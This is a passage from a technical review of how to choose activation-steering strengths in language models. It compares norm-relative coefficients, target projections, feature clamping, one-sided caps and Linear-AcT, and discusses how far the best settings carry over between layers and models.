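| Shi | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 10 | last prompt token | classifier weights | 0.09 to 0.14, as reported |
| Raj | four models, seven depths | from the start of the answer | averaged pairs | 0.20 |
| *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* | vision-language models, one layer | image | emotion vectors | 0.5 |
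| Jalal-Kamali | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 40 | answer | difference of means | 0.25 to 0.99 |
| Xenos and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15; Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | generated tokens | filtered difference of means | 0 to 1, searched |

An informal experiment that tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mention the Eiffel Tower also worked best with a coefficient of about half the activation norm. It added a sparse autoencoder's decoder vector to every token at layer 15. At the best setting, the answers scored 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower but only 0.78 for fluency, compared with a fluency of 1.55 when a prompt simply asked for the tower. The fraction is approximate because the norm estimate came from the opening lines of *Moby Dick*, while the steering took place on chat prompts and answers.

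These values are mainly useful for choosing a range to search, because they span more than a factor of ten and come from experiments that differ in almost everything that could affect the best setting. The search also needs fine enough steps. Xenos and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the best for each concept. That step size is reasonable for their vectors, but it would skip the 0.07 that was enough to change the damage assessments in *FearCaut-Qwen*.

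A small fraction doesn't guarantee a specific effect either. Shi compared the learned direction with two random ones at a coefficient of 40, nominally a relative strength of 0.09. The learned direction changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.72 on average, ignoring sign, and the random directions by 0.78 and 0.64. Random additions of the same length thus had around 40% of the effect. In Raj's experiments, random vectors had almost no average effect, but Raj counted movement toward the intended answer as positive and movement away from it as negative, so random shifts could cancel. Shi's measure ignores the sign and shows how much an arbitrary addition disturbs the model. (If Shi's relative strength was really closer to 0.8, the large disturbance is less surprising.)

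Raj's results give better evidence that the fraction is a useful measure of dose. In each of the four models, Raj tested 14 interventions that had passed limits on capability loss, and measured how much each one worsened the model's prediction of Wikipedia text. The rank correlation between $\eta$ and this loss ranged from 0.56 for Llama 2 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1. The correlation with losses on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, was weaker, at 0.47 to 0.53. Even within one model, $\eta$ predicts some kinds of damage better than others, so users still have to test the abilities that matter for their application.

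## Coefficients set by a target projection

A target projection specifies where an activation should end up, whereas a fixed multiplier or a fraction of the norm specifies how much to add to it.

### A different addition for every token

To bring the projection $p = h \cdot \hat v$ to a chosen value $t$, add the difference:

$$h' = h + (t - p)\,\hat v$$

Because $\hat v$ has length 1, the new projection is $p + (t - p) = t$. The part of $h$ at right angles to $\hat v$ doesn't change.

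With a target projection of $t = 40$, a token whose projection $p$ is 5 receives 35 units, a token at 30 receives 10, and a token at 40 receives none. A token at 50 receives −10 units, which weakens the concept at that token. The relative strength $|t - p| / \|h\|$ therefore also varies by token.

Adding a constant 20 would take the same four tokens to 25, 50, 60 and 70, leaving the lowest and highest 45 units apart, whereas the target projection brings all four to the same value.

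### Choosing the target

A natural target is the mean projection of texts that show the concept, since $t - p$ is then the distance to a typical example. A percentile of those projections works better as a lower limit, because the user knows what share of the sample already meets it. Both targets are measured in the model's activation units.

A target cosine $\gamma$ doesn't depend on those units, but the projection it requires is different for each token. Suppose $\|h\| = 100$, $p = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.4$. Raising the projection to 40 isn't enough, because the addition also makes $h$ longer. The part of $h$ at right angles to $\hat v$ has length $\sqrt{100^2 - 10^2} \approx 99.5$ and stays the same, so the required projection is

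$$t = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,\sqrt{\|h\|^2 - p^2} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1 - 0.16}} \times 99.5 \approx 43.4$$

The addition is 43.4 − 10 = 33.4 units. The new norm is about 108.6, so the new cosine is 43.4 / 108.6 ≈ 0.4. A token with the same starting cosine and twice the norm would receive twice the addition, as it would under per-token scaling.

Aparin and Gaintseva used this calculation for the additions they compared with rotations. For constant additions, they searched for the coefficient that gave the desired cosine on average, but the cosine at individual tokens still differed from that target by varying amounts.

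### Instruction vectors

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) set coefficients this way to make models follow formatting instructions. For an instruction such as "answer in JSON", they ran a set of requests with and without the instruction, averaged the difference between the activations at the last prompt token, and scaled the result to length 1. The target was the mean projection of the activations from the requests that included the instruction. During generation, they applied the formula at one layer and every token position.

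They tested instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B on 163 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. The instructions included writing in lowercase, avoiding commas and answering in a particular language. They chose the layer for each instruction using separate prompts and a perplexity check, and left the model unsteered if no layer helped.

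When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, the models complied about 10% of the time without steering, mostly by accident, and about 30% with it. When the prompt did include it, compliance without steering was between 60% and 90%, and steering noticeably increased it in two of the four models. The formula partly predicts this smaller gain. If the prompt already contains the instruction, the projection at its last token should be close to the target on average, so steering should add little at that position.

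Steering lowered the quality of the answers about as much as writing the instruction into the prompt did. In a few cases the model repeated itself or produced nonsense. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the layer search was sometimes the cause. Another possible cause is that they measured the target at the last prompt token but enforced it on every token, including generated tokens whose normal projections may be quite different.

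The target also doesn't help if the vector lacks the necessary detail. One instruction was to end with a specific sentence, which varied by prompt. Averaging over those prompts mixed the sentences together, and steering worked less reliably.

Answer length has no single right target, so Stolfo and colleagues set the coefficient by hand. When asked for a movie plot, Phi-3 wrote 324, 228, 203, 81 and 23 words with coefficients of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 on a conciseness vector. For instructions to include or exclude a word, they started from the target formula and then searched nearby values, so the formula replaced only part of the tuning. Their results show that the scheme works, but they didn't test whether it works better than a constant addition along the same vectors.

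### Clamping an autoencoder feature

Clamping sets a sparse autoencoder feature to a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen do this in three steps. They encode the activation as a list of feature values, replace the value $z_f$ of the chosen feature with $a$, and decode the edited list. They then add back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Everything except the edited feature cancels, which leaves

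$$h' = h + (a - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's decoder vector. This has the same form as the target-projection formula, but $z_f$ comes from the autoencoder's encoder and is generally not equal to $h \cdot d_f$. Encoding $h'$ again needn't give exactly $a$ either.

Sparse features are zero on most tokens, and on those tokens clamping adds the same vector $a\,d_f$. Clamping therefore differs from adding a constant vector only on tokens where the feature is already active.

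The strength setting is the feature value itself. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and chose the best one for each feature, because they didn't expect one value to suit them all. Some papers instead use multiples of the feature's largest activation. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses one or two times the feature's average activation on cases that contain the concept, which is the autoencoder's version of a mean-projection target. A well-measured target doesn't guarantee success, though. The paper concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors.

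Clamping can also lower a feature it is meant to raise. If $a = 30$, a token at 10 goes up by 20, but a token at 50 goes down by 20. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a constant addition instead because it measures how consistently a feature affects the output, and an intervention that changed sign between contexts would spoil the measurement.

### Limits that act on one side

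A one-sided limit avoids the change of sign by correcting only the tokens that fall short. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call their version activation capping, although it sets a minimum:

$$h' = h - \hat v\,\min(p - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $p$ is below the threshold $\tau$, this adds $\tau - p$ units to bring the projection up to $\tau$. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

The assistant axis runs from the model's average activation while it plays other characters to its average activation as the default assistant. Projections onto this axis fell in conversations where the model slipped out of its usual role, for example with emotionally vulnerable users. The cap acts only when the projection drops too low, whereas a constant addition would push every answer toward the assistant, including those that needed no correction.

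Lu and colleagues set the steering strength as a percentile. They projected 912,000 responses onto the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability and was close to the default assistant's average projection. Most of these responses came from prompts that assigned another character, so the assistant's average should be near the high end of the distribution, and the percentile is probably counted down from that end. Anyone who copies the method should check that the threshold is near the assistant's average and not rely on the number 25.

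Capping the projection at a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Caps at neighboring layers shouldn't accumulate as constant additions do, because if the first correction persists, the projection at the next layer is already near the limit and needs little further correction.

On prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may slightly overstate how well capping works, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to select the layers and the threshold.

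Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared one-sided methods with a constant addition. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. A classifier supplied both the steering direction and a boundary $m$ between good and bad projections. They tested three rules:

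- The constant addition uses the gap between the two classes' mean projections as its unit.
- The target method moves each token below $m$ to the mean of the good class plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Here a coefficient of 1 means one standard deviation beyond a typical good answer.
- The mirror method adds $2\alpha(m - p)$ to each token below $m$. A coefficient of 0.5 brings the token to the boundary, and a coefficient of 1 takes it equally far onto the other side.

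In Llama, all three methods raised honesty to roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion to roughly 71 to 78 at the best layers. They differed mainly in side effects. Constant addition damaged general capabilities the most and caused much more repetition in conversations of five to ten turns. The mirror method preserved capabilities best. The target method was nearly as good, losing capability only when it steered Llama toward honesty.

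This is the most direct evidence for using the projection, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a target. Both of the better methods also left good tokens unchanged, which may account for most of their advantage. The target method also has a jump that the cap lacks. If the boundary is 20 and the target is 40, a token at 19.9 moves to 40 while a token at 20.1 doesn't move.

Herbster and colleagues calculated the standard deviation from activations averaged over whole responses. These averages vary less than activations at individual tokens, so one standard deviation is a smaller step than it would be if calculated token by token.

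### Moving part of the way

A less drastic option is to cover only a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance to the target:

$$h' = h + \lambda(t - p)\,\hat v$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $t = 40$, tokens with projections of 5 and 50 move to 22.5 and 45, so the gap between them halves instead of disappearing.

Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, applies the idea to a whole distribution of values. It treats each entry of the activation separately and doesn't use a single steering direction. For one entry, it collects the values from ordinary texts and from texts with the concept, sorts both lists, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line $T(x) = \omega x + \beta$ through the pairs. The intervention then moves the entry a fraction of the way to its matched value:

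$$x' = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda\,T(x)$$

For example, suppose the ordinary values are 0, 2 and 4 and the values with the concept are 9, 10 and 11. The line is $T(x) = 9 + 0.5x$. A value of 4 moves to 7.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 11 at $\lambda = 1$. The full move, at $\lambda = 1$, gives the ordinary values the same average and spread as the target values.

A target projection has slope $\omega = 0$ and sends every value along $\hat v$ to $\beta$, while adding a constant has slope 1 and keeps the spread of the values. Linear-AcT estimates the slope from data.

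Here the strength $\lambda$ has a natural end point at $\lambda = 1$, where the activations should match those of the target texts. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with ordinary multipliers, which have no upper bound and no fixed meaning across models. They fit the maps layer by layer with the earlier maps active, so each map accounts for the changes already made. When reducing a concept, they also leave unchanged any value outside the range seen in the source texts.

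In tests of Linear-AcT, $\lambda = 1$ worked best across tasks. It reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.6% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.4% in Llama 3 8B, while lowering MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. In tests that steered Gemma to write about a given concept, the concept appeared most often near $\lambda = 1$, and text quality fell quickly beyond that. For a version of Li and colleagues' truthfulness method, the best multiplier was 8 for toxicity in Gemma, 3 for toxicity in Llama, 2 for truthfulness in both models, and about 5 for adding concepts.

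Fitting the spread seems to matter less than moving the average by the right distance. A version of Linear-AcT with the slope fixed at 1 reduced toxicity as well as the full method and was within one percentage point of it on the stricter TruthfulQA score. However, it needed a setting of about 2.5 to add concepts, so its scale was less consistent.

Linear-AcT's bounded strength setting makes the search easier, but the method isn't better for every concept. Xenos and colleagues later included it among their baselines. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.58 on AxBench, compared with 0.41 for a difference-of-means vector, but 50.9 out of 100 for expressing emotions, compared with 61.9 for the vector.

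The table shows the rules applied to four tokens, with $t = 40$ and a boundary of 20 for the rules that need one. The partial move uses $\lambda = 0.5$, and the mirror method uses $\alpha = 1$.

| Rule | Token at 5 | Token at 18 | Token at 30 | Token at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition of 20 | 25 | 38 | 50 | 70 |
| Target projection | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Minimum of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
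| Target only below the boundary | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Mirror at the boundary | 35 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| Partial move | 22.5 | 29 | 35 | 45 |

### A projection of zero doesn't mean the concept is absent

The offset that activations share also contributes to $p$, which all these rules use as a measure of the concept. In the earlier difference-of-means example, the average activation was $(6, 2)$ with the concept and $(3, -2)$ without it, so their projections onto $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$ are 5.2 and 0.2. Adding a shared offset of $(100, 0)$ raises them to 65.2 and 60.2, so a projection of 60 now means that the concept is missing.

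A target measured on texts with the concept still works, because the offset is in both $t$ and $p$ and cancels from $t - p$. Ignoring the offset when choosing a target can cause large errors. Setting $t = 0$, a common way to remove a concept, would remove 60 units unrelated to the concept. A target cosine of 0.4 would steer *away* from the concept, since even the average activation without it has a cosine of 0.58.

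The remedy is to measure projections from a baseline $p_0$, such as the mean projection on neutral text. Removing the concept then means setting $t = p_0$. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues for such a baseline and reports that it made refusals more predictable and stopped certain models from producing nonsense when steered. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that setting the projection to zero is the smallest change that removes a concept's linear trace if activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, but real activations meet neither condition.

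Jorgensen and colleagues built steering vectors for story genres in GPT-2 XL and found that the offset can obscure the differences between them. Before they subtracted the average activation on general text, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed most strongly to the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, which they call mean-centring, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical". They also made vectors that trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. At layer 15, mean-centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, though it didn't help at every layer. These experiments corrected the steering vector rather than a target, but the same offset enters $p$.

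### Other features in the projection

Subtracting a baseline removes only what all activations share. Any feature that varies between texts and isn't orthogonal to $\hat v$ still changes $p$. In Xenos and colleagues' experiment with a skewed dataset, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with a topic direction. A token that extends 50 units along that direction would have a projection of 42.5 from the topic alone. With a target of 40, the method would subtract 2.5 units along $\hat v$, even if the concept were absent. A constant coefficient would at least add the same amount of topic content to every token.

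*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) addresses this for several known concepts at once. Suppose two unit directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a cosine of 0.5, and an activation equals $10u_2$. Its projection onto $u_1$ is 5, although it contains none of $u_1$. The method instead finds the amounts $z_1$ and $z_2$ for which $z_1u_1 + z_2u_2$ reproduces the activation, here 0 and 10. The user can then set $z_1$ to a target without changing $z_2$ or anything outside these directions. The method can separate only concepts for which the user has a direction, so an unnoticed topic would still distort the result.

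### Lost variation

A strict target gives every token, including punctuation, the same projection. If later layers use the original differences in projection between tokens, steering removes that information along with the unwanted behavior.

Moving every token's projection exactly to the target changes activations more than is necessary to match the target on average. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that adding a constant vector matches the average activation of another class with the least mean squared change. If projections average 25 below the target with a standard deviation of 15, adding 25 to each gives a mean squared change of $25^2 = 625$. Moving every token exactly to the target raises this to $25^2 + 15^2 = 850$, and the additional 225 comes entirely from removing the differences between tokens.

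It isn't clear how much this flattening matters in practice. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, the target method did less damage than the constant addition, so a model can evidently tolerate some flattening along one direction. The mirror method preserved capabilities best. That may be because it keeps the differences between the tokens it moves, though in reverse order, but its much smaller changes near the boundary could explain the result equally well.

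### Measuring the target again

A target in activation units applies only to the layer and model where the user measured it. If projections grow with depth at the same 4.5% per layer as GPT-2 XL's norms, a target of 43 at one layer corresponds to about 104 twenty layers later. Reusing 43 there would reverse the intended steering for any token that already expresses the concept to a normal degree, because it would lower that token's projection. A multiplier reused from another layer or model usually only makes the steering too weak or too strong.

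Lu and colleagues therefore computed a separate axis for every layer. The threshold also depends on the text used to calibrate it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the default state of Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. Only English was above the threshold calibrated on English, so the cap would alter ordinary answers in the other 30.

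## Whether settings carry over between layers and models

Scaling by the activation norm removes one large source of variation between layers and models. In published experiments, the best fraction of the norm, the best depth and the amount of damage still differ from model to model, so a setting from one model is only a starting point for the next.

### Raw coefficients and model size

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris, they added a difference-of-means vector while the model processed a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely words such as "Eiffel" became.

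With a raw vector, one coefficient and one layer, the steering effect rose steadily across the Qwen3 series from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models seemed easier to steer.

But the raw vector's norm ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm across these models, so the same coefficient was a stronger intervention in some than in others. If the activation starts at right angles to the vector, a coefficient of 1 turns it by 7 degrees at 12% and 15 degrees at 27%. Adding 20% of the activation norm in every model would require coefficients between 0.74 and 1.67, which can't be calculated from the number of parameters.

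Wu and colleagues point out that uncorrected units can make steering falsely appear less effective in larger models as easily as more effective. They cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrastive activation addition became less effective as Llama 2 models grew.

### One fraction at one depth

The audit next fixed the relative strength at 1 and the layer at two thirds of the model's depth. It also used a stricter test with paired concepts. The Paris vector passed if it made Paris words more likely relative to Tokyo words, the Tokyo vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither.

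The table compares the share of concepts that passed at this fixed setting with the share that passed after a search over three depths (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and five relative strengths from 0.25 to 4. The search picked the combination that worked best on three quarters of the concepts and tested it on the remaining quarter.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed setting | Pass rate, searched setting | Mean effect, searched setting |
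|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

A fixed fraction at a fixed depth therefore gave erratic results even within one family. Some of this variation may be noise. The searched rates use 24 concepts, but the fixed-setting rates correspond to 4, 7, 2, 4 and 2 passes out of 8, which matches the size of the audit's initial concept set. If the fixed settings were tested only on that set, one concept would move the rate by 12.5 points. If all five models had the same true pass rate, chance would produce a spread this wide roughly 8% of the time.

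Wu and colleagues attribute the pass rates mainly to the choice of layer. The best depth in the search was about 0.8 for every model, so a depth of two thirds was too shallow for all of them. But a mismatch shared by all the models explains low pass rates better than uneven ones. The best strength varied more between models than the best layer did, which could account for the unevenness. The true best depth may be greater than 0.8, since that was the deepest option in the search.

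Searching for the best setting in each model didn't make the effects equal either. Across all 17 models, the mean effect ranged from 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B to 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some of this range may come from differences in how models split words into tokens, and the audit used a coarser search for the largest models.

None of these numbers measure damage to the text, which a score based on the probabilities of a few words can't detect. In one Llama 3.1 8B example, a Paris vector with a relative strength of 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and left it fluent. At 0.35, the model wrote little except "Parisian", "Paris" and "France". The lowest strength in the audit's search was 0.25, so much of the search may have covered strengths at which this model can't write a sentence.

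### Why normalization can't take the credit

It would be easy to conclude that normalizing the coefficient made the trend with model size disappear. The audit's own breakdown doesn't support this.

The original trend came from a raw coefficient, a fixed setting and a score based on the probability of the first token of a concept word. Wu and colleagues reran the comparison with the paired-concept score and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations of raw or normalized strength with a fixed or searched setting. Changing the score was enough to make the trend insignificant, since the raw coefficient at the fixed setting now gave a slope of 0.22 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.62.

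Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. The four combinations don't test this for normalization, because none pairs a normalized coefficient with the original score.

They don't establish that the slope is zero, either. The normalized and searched combination had a slope of 0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to 4.05. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so a slope at the upper end would mean a rise of 18 units, more than the largest effect in the table above. This breakdown used only three prompts per concept. The main analysis used six and narrowed the interval to between −0.11 and 0.73. Even so, Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

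The better argument for normalization is that the same raw coefficient adds a different fraction of the norm in each model, so it is a poor unit for comparing models whether or not there is a trend. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal fractions of the norm may not have equal effects on the model.

Storing the weights of Qwen3 32B at 8 bits instead of 16, however, barely changed the result. The mean effects at the two precisions were 4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping confidence intervals.

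### The best depth depends on the model and the vector

Raj searched for the best layer separately for each of seven behaviors in four models. The table's last column gives each model's average rise in the probability of the intended answer on new questions, over all the settings Raj selected for that model.

| Model | Selected layers | Fractional depth | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 11 to 13 | 0.35 to 0.42 | 16.8 points |
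| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12 to 16 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 8.8 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 to 15 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 16.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17 to 19 | 0.63 to 0.70 | 8.1 points |

Fractional depth carries over fairly well among the three 32-layer models but not to Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers. Using the most common depth for Llama 2, 0.42, would mean steering Qwen2.5 at layer 11, six layers before the earliest one Raj selected. Raj built each vector from the model it would steer, so the results test reuse of the settings but not of the vectors. Reusing the vectors would be harder because different models don't share a set of directions.

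The audit's preferred depth of 0.8 is later than any in Raj's table, but the models, vectors and scores all differ. An addition near the end of a model can act almost directly on the choice of the next word, which suits a test that counts Paris words. A behavior such as accepting correction may need more layers after the addition to take effect. If this is right, the best layer depends on what is being steered, and users can't look up a single one for each model.

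*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making models answer in a chosen language, found yet another pattern, in which weak additions were enough at earlier layers but later layers needed stronger ones. Activation norms that grow with depth would produce this result if the additions weren't scaled to those norms. The benchmark also found that language-specific information is concentrated in roughly layers 16 to 32, so the layers where a concept is most visible aren't necessarily the ones that need the weakest steering.

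Taimeskhanov and colleagues varied the coefficient at an early, a middle and a late layer, and found that the concept's probability changed more erratically at the early layer. This may be partly because early layers have smaller norms.

### Equal relative strength at seven depths

Raj also ran a test that holds the relative strength fixed. Raj's rescaled vectors all have length $m_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, where the average activation norm is $r_\ell$, so adding 20% of the norm takes a coefficient of

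$$\alpha_\ell = 0.20\,\frac{r_\ell}{m_\ell}$$

If the steering vectors have length 10, this gives a coefficient of 2 at a layer with an average norm of 100, and 4 at a layer with an average norm of 200.

Raj used this rule at seven depths between 0.25 and 0.75 in each of four models. At each depth, Raj steered with each behavior's vector in turn and measured the change in the other six behaviors, for example how much a refusal vector changes sycophancy. The seven behaviors form 42 ordered pairs, which gives 1,176 measurements across all models and depths.

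The average absolute change was about 3.6 percentage points at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. Additions of equal relative strength therefore had about two to six times as much effect at 0.42 as at the other depths. The effect also changes abruptly with depth. In a 32-layer model, 0.42 is layer 13, and the nearest depths tested are only about three layers away.

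The angle between two behaviors' vectors modestly predicted whether steering one behavior would raise or lower the other, with a rank correlation of 0.29. It didn't explain these differences in size, since the correlation between how strongly the vectors aligned and the size of the effect was only 0.04.

This experiment measures side effects on other behaviors, which may not peak at the same layer as the intended effect. But layer 13 was the most common choice for intended effects in all three 32-layer models, so the two probably peak at similar layers. The published average pools the four models, so it may not show a later peak in Qwen2.5. The earlier layer-by-layer test in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* measured the intended behavior, and there too equal fractions worked only within a band of layers.

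Equal fractions may do more harm near the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to use the geometry of a sparse autoencoder feature's neighbors to predict how strongly the feature needs steering. It used the same grid of coefficients at several layers. In its 2-billion-parameter model, the text became incoherent at layer 24, 92% of the way through. The paper attributes this to the activation norm, which was about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times the force.

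This explanation holds only if the coefficients multiply the norm. The additions were then 2.5 times longer at the later layer but equally strong relative to the norm, so the collapse is evidence that a coefficient set as a fraction of the norm doesn't carry over to the last layers. If the coefficients were plain lengths, the larger norm would have made the additions relatively weaker, and the collapse would need another cause.

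At 86% of the 9-billion-parameter model's depth, most features needed coefficients larger than any in the grid. The same grid was too strong for a late layer in the smaller model.

### Damage follows relative strength more closely than benefit does

Raj's measurements of damage are more regular. For each behavior and steering direction, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest gain among those that kept drops in three benchmark scores within three percentage points. Within each model, the rank correlation between the strength of these interventions relative to the norm and the loss on Wikipedia text was between 0.56 and 0.91. With all four models pooled, the correlation was 0.819, so a larger fraction of the norm usually meant more damage, even between interventions in different models.

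The ranking carries over better than the amounts. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model but only 0.63 for all the models together. We would expect this if damage rose roughly linearly with the fraction in each model, but faster in some models than in others.

Relative strength plausibly tracks damage better than benefit because any addition reduces the share of the token's original content in the next block's input, by an amount that depends on $\eta$ and the starting angle, whatever the added direction represents. A benefit also requires later layers to respond to the direction as intended, which depends on the layer and the model. The near-zero average effect of Raj's random vectors is consistent with this explanation.

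The evidence is still indirect. The depth experiment held $\eta$ constant and measured effects on behavior, while the damage measurements let $\eta$ vary and came from layers that already worked well. A proper comparison would have to measure both benefit and damage over the same range of strengths at every depth. Raj's selection rule also keeps only the coefficient with the largest acceptable gain, so its results don't show how benefit changes with strength.

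Models also differ in what breaks first. The limiting benchmark was often MMLU for Llama 3.1, but HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, for the other three models. When Raj let the steered models write freely, only Llama 3.1 produced answers that never ended, on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. A user who moves a setting to a new model therefore can't rely on the old model's weak points to decide what to test.

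### Fractions selected in three models

Xenos and colleagues scaled each addition to the activation norm of the token they were steering and searched for the best fraction of that norm in three models. The best fraction varied, although they argue that a fraction has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. Their argument holds for the size of the addition relative to the norm.

On TruthfulQA, difference-of-means vectors worked best at 0.7 of the activation norm in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.6 in Qwen3 8B and 0.4 in Gemma 2 9B. Selecting the fraction separately on two splits of the questions gave the same choice for each model. At these fractions, adding the vector turns an activation that starts at right angles to it by 35 degrees in Llama and 22 degrees in Gemma.

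The best fraction for their filtered vectors varied more between the two splits. It was 0.6 and 0.8 in Llama, 0.7 and 0.9 in Qwen, and 0.4 and 0.8 in Gemma. In Gemma it doubled even though the model and layer stayed the same, but the search also changed the filter between splits, so the vectors weren't identical.

The AxBench results cover 50 concepts, each with its own chosen fraction. The table gives the median fraction and, in brackets, the range. The last column gives the median difference between the largest and smallest fractions chosen for the same concept across the three models.

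| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.5 (0.1 to 1) | 0.75 (0.1 to 1) | 0.7 (0.1 to 1) | 0.5 |
| Filtered | 0.6 (0 to 0.9) | 0.6 (0.2 to 1) | 0.7 (0.1 to 1) | 0.3 |

The medians are close, especially for the filtered vectors, but results for individual concepts vary widely. With difference of means, the best fraction for fishing words was 0.1 in Llama and Qwen and 0.9 in Gemma.

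Steering probably failed in many of the cases where the chosen value was extreme. The AxBench score is a harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so it is zero whenever the concept doesn't appear. If a vector never produces the concept, every strength scores about the same and the choice between them is arbitrary. For a concept about Java output commands, the other five additive and interpolating methods in Llama all ended up at the lowest value in their tables, while the filtered vector worked best at 0.7. When the chosen value is 1, the real optimum may instead lie beyond the range searched.

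The fraction selected for difference of means was 0.1 or 1 for 19 of the 50 concepts in Llama, 20 in Qwen and 13 in Gemma. Without these concepts, the medians become 0.6 for Llama, 0.85 for Qwen and 0.7 for Gemma, so Qwen's is still the highest and Llama's the lowest. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama needed the largest fraction and Gemma the smallest, so a single correction factor for each model can't fit both results.

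The best fraction is more consistent across concepts for the filtered vectors. Between 31 and 37 of the 50 concepts in each model worked best at a fraction from 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 9 to 16 for difference of means. The fraction needed may vary less when vectors are cleaner, or cleaner vectors may fail less often, leaving fewer concepts whose best fraction is arbitrary. A fraction of about 0.6 is a reasonable first guess for a filtered vector in these models, but the tables don't show how much worse the results would be than with each concept's own best value.

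The individual choices of strength are less certain because Xenos and colleagues picked the highest-scoring strength using only ten test instructions per concept, without checking it on separate instructions. They also steered at one layer per model, at fractional depths of 0.48 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.51 in Gemma, so some of the differences between models could be due to depth.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the filtered vectors' median fraction was 0.6, well above the 0.35 at which the audit's Paris vector made the same model repeat itself. This is despite the AxBench score counting fluency. The audit used a different kind of vector and steered much later in the model, so a fraction that is safe for one vector and layer can be unsafe for another vector and layer in the same model.

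### Fractions compared with target projections

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that sets a fraction of the norm and a target projection in one model and reuses both in another.

Xenos and colleagues also tested Linear-AcT, which allows a rough substitute. Its strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (activations move fully to their values on texts with the concept). On AxBench, the median best strength was 0.7 in Llama and 0.8 in both Qwen and Gemma. But the best strength for an individual concept typically differed by 0.6 between models, more than for either kind of vector in the table. On both TruthfulQA splits, the best strength was 1 in Llama and Qwen, while in Gemma it was 0.4 on one split and 1 on the other.

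Rodríguez and colleagues found more consistent settings for Linear-AcT, with the full move working best across their tasks. The AxBench figures suggest that the best strength can vary even when a method has a natural end point. Failed steering again complicates the comparison, because the selected strength was 0 for 6 concepts in Llama, 7 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Linear-AcT also isn't a direct test of a target projection, because it changes several layers and fits a separate line to each entry of the activation.

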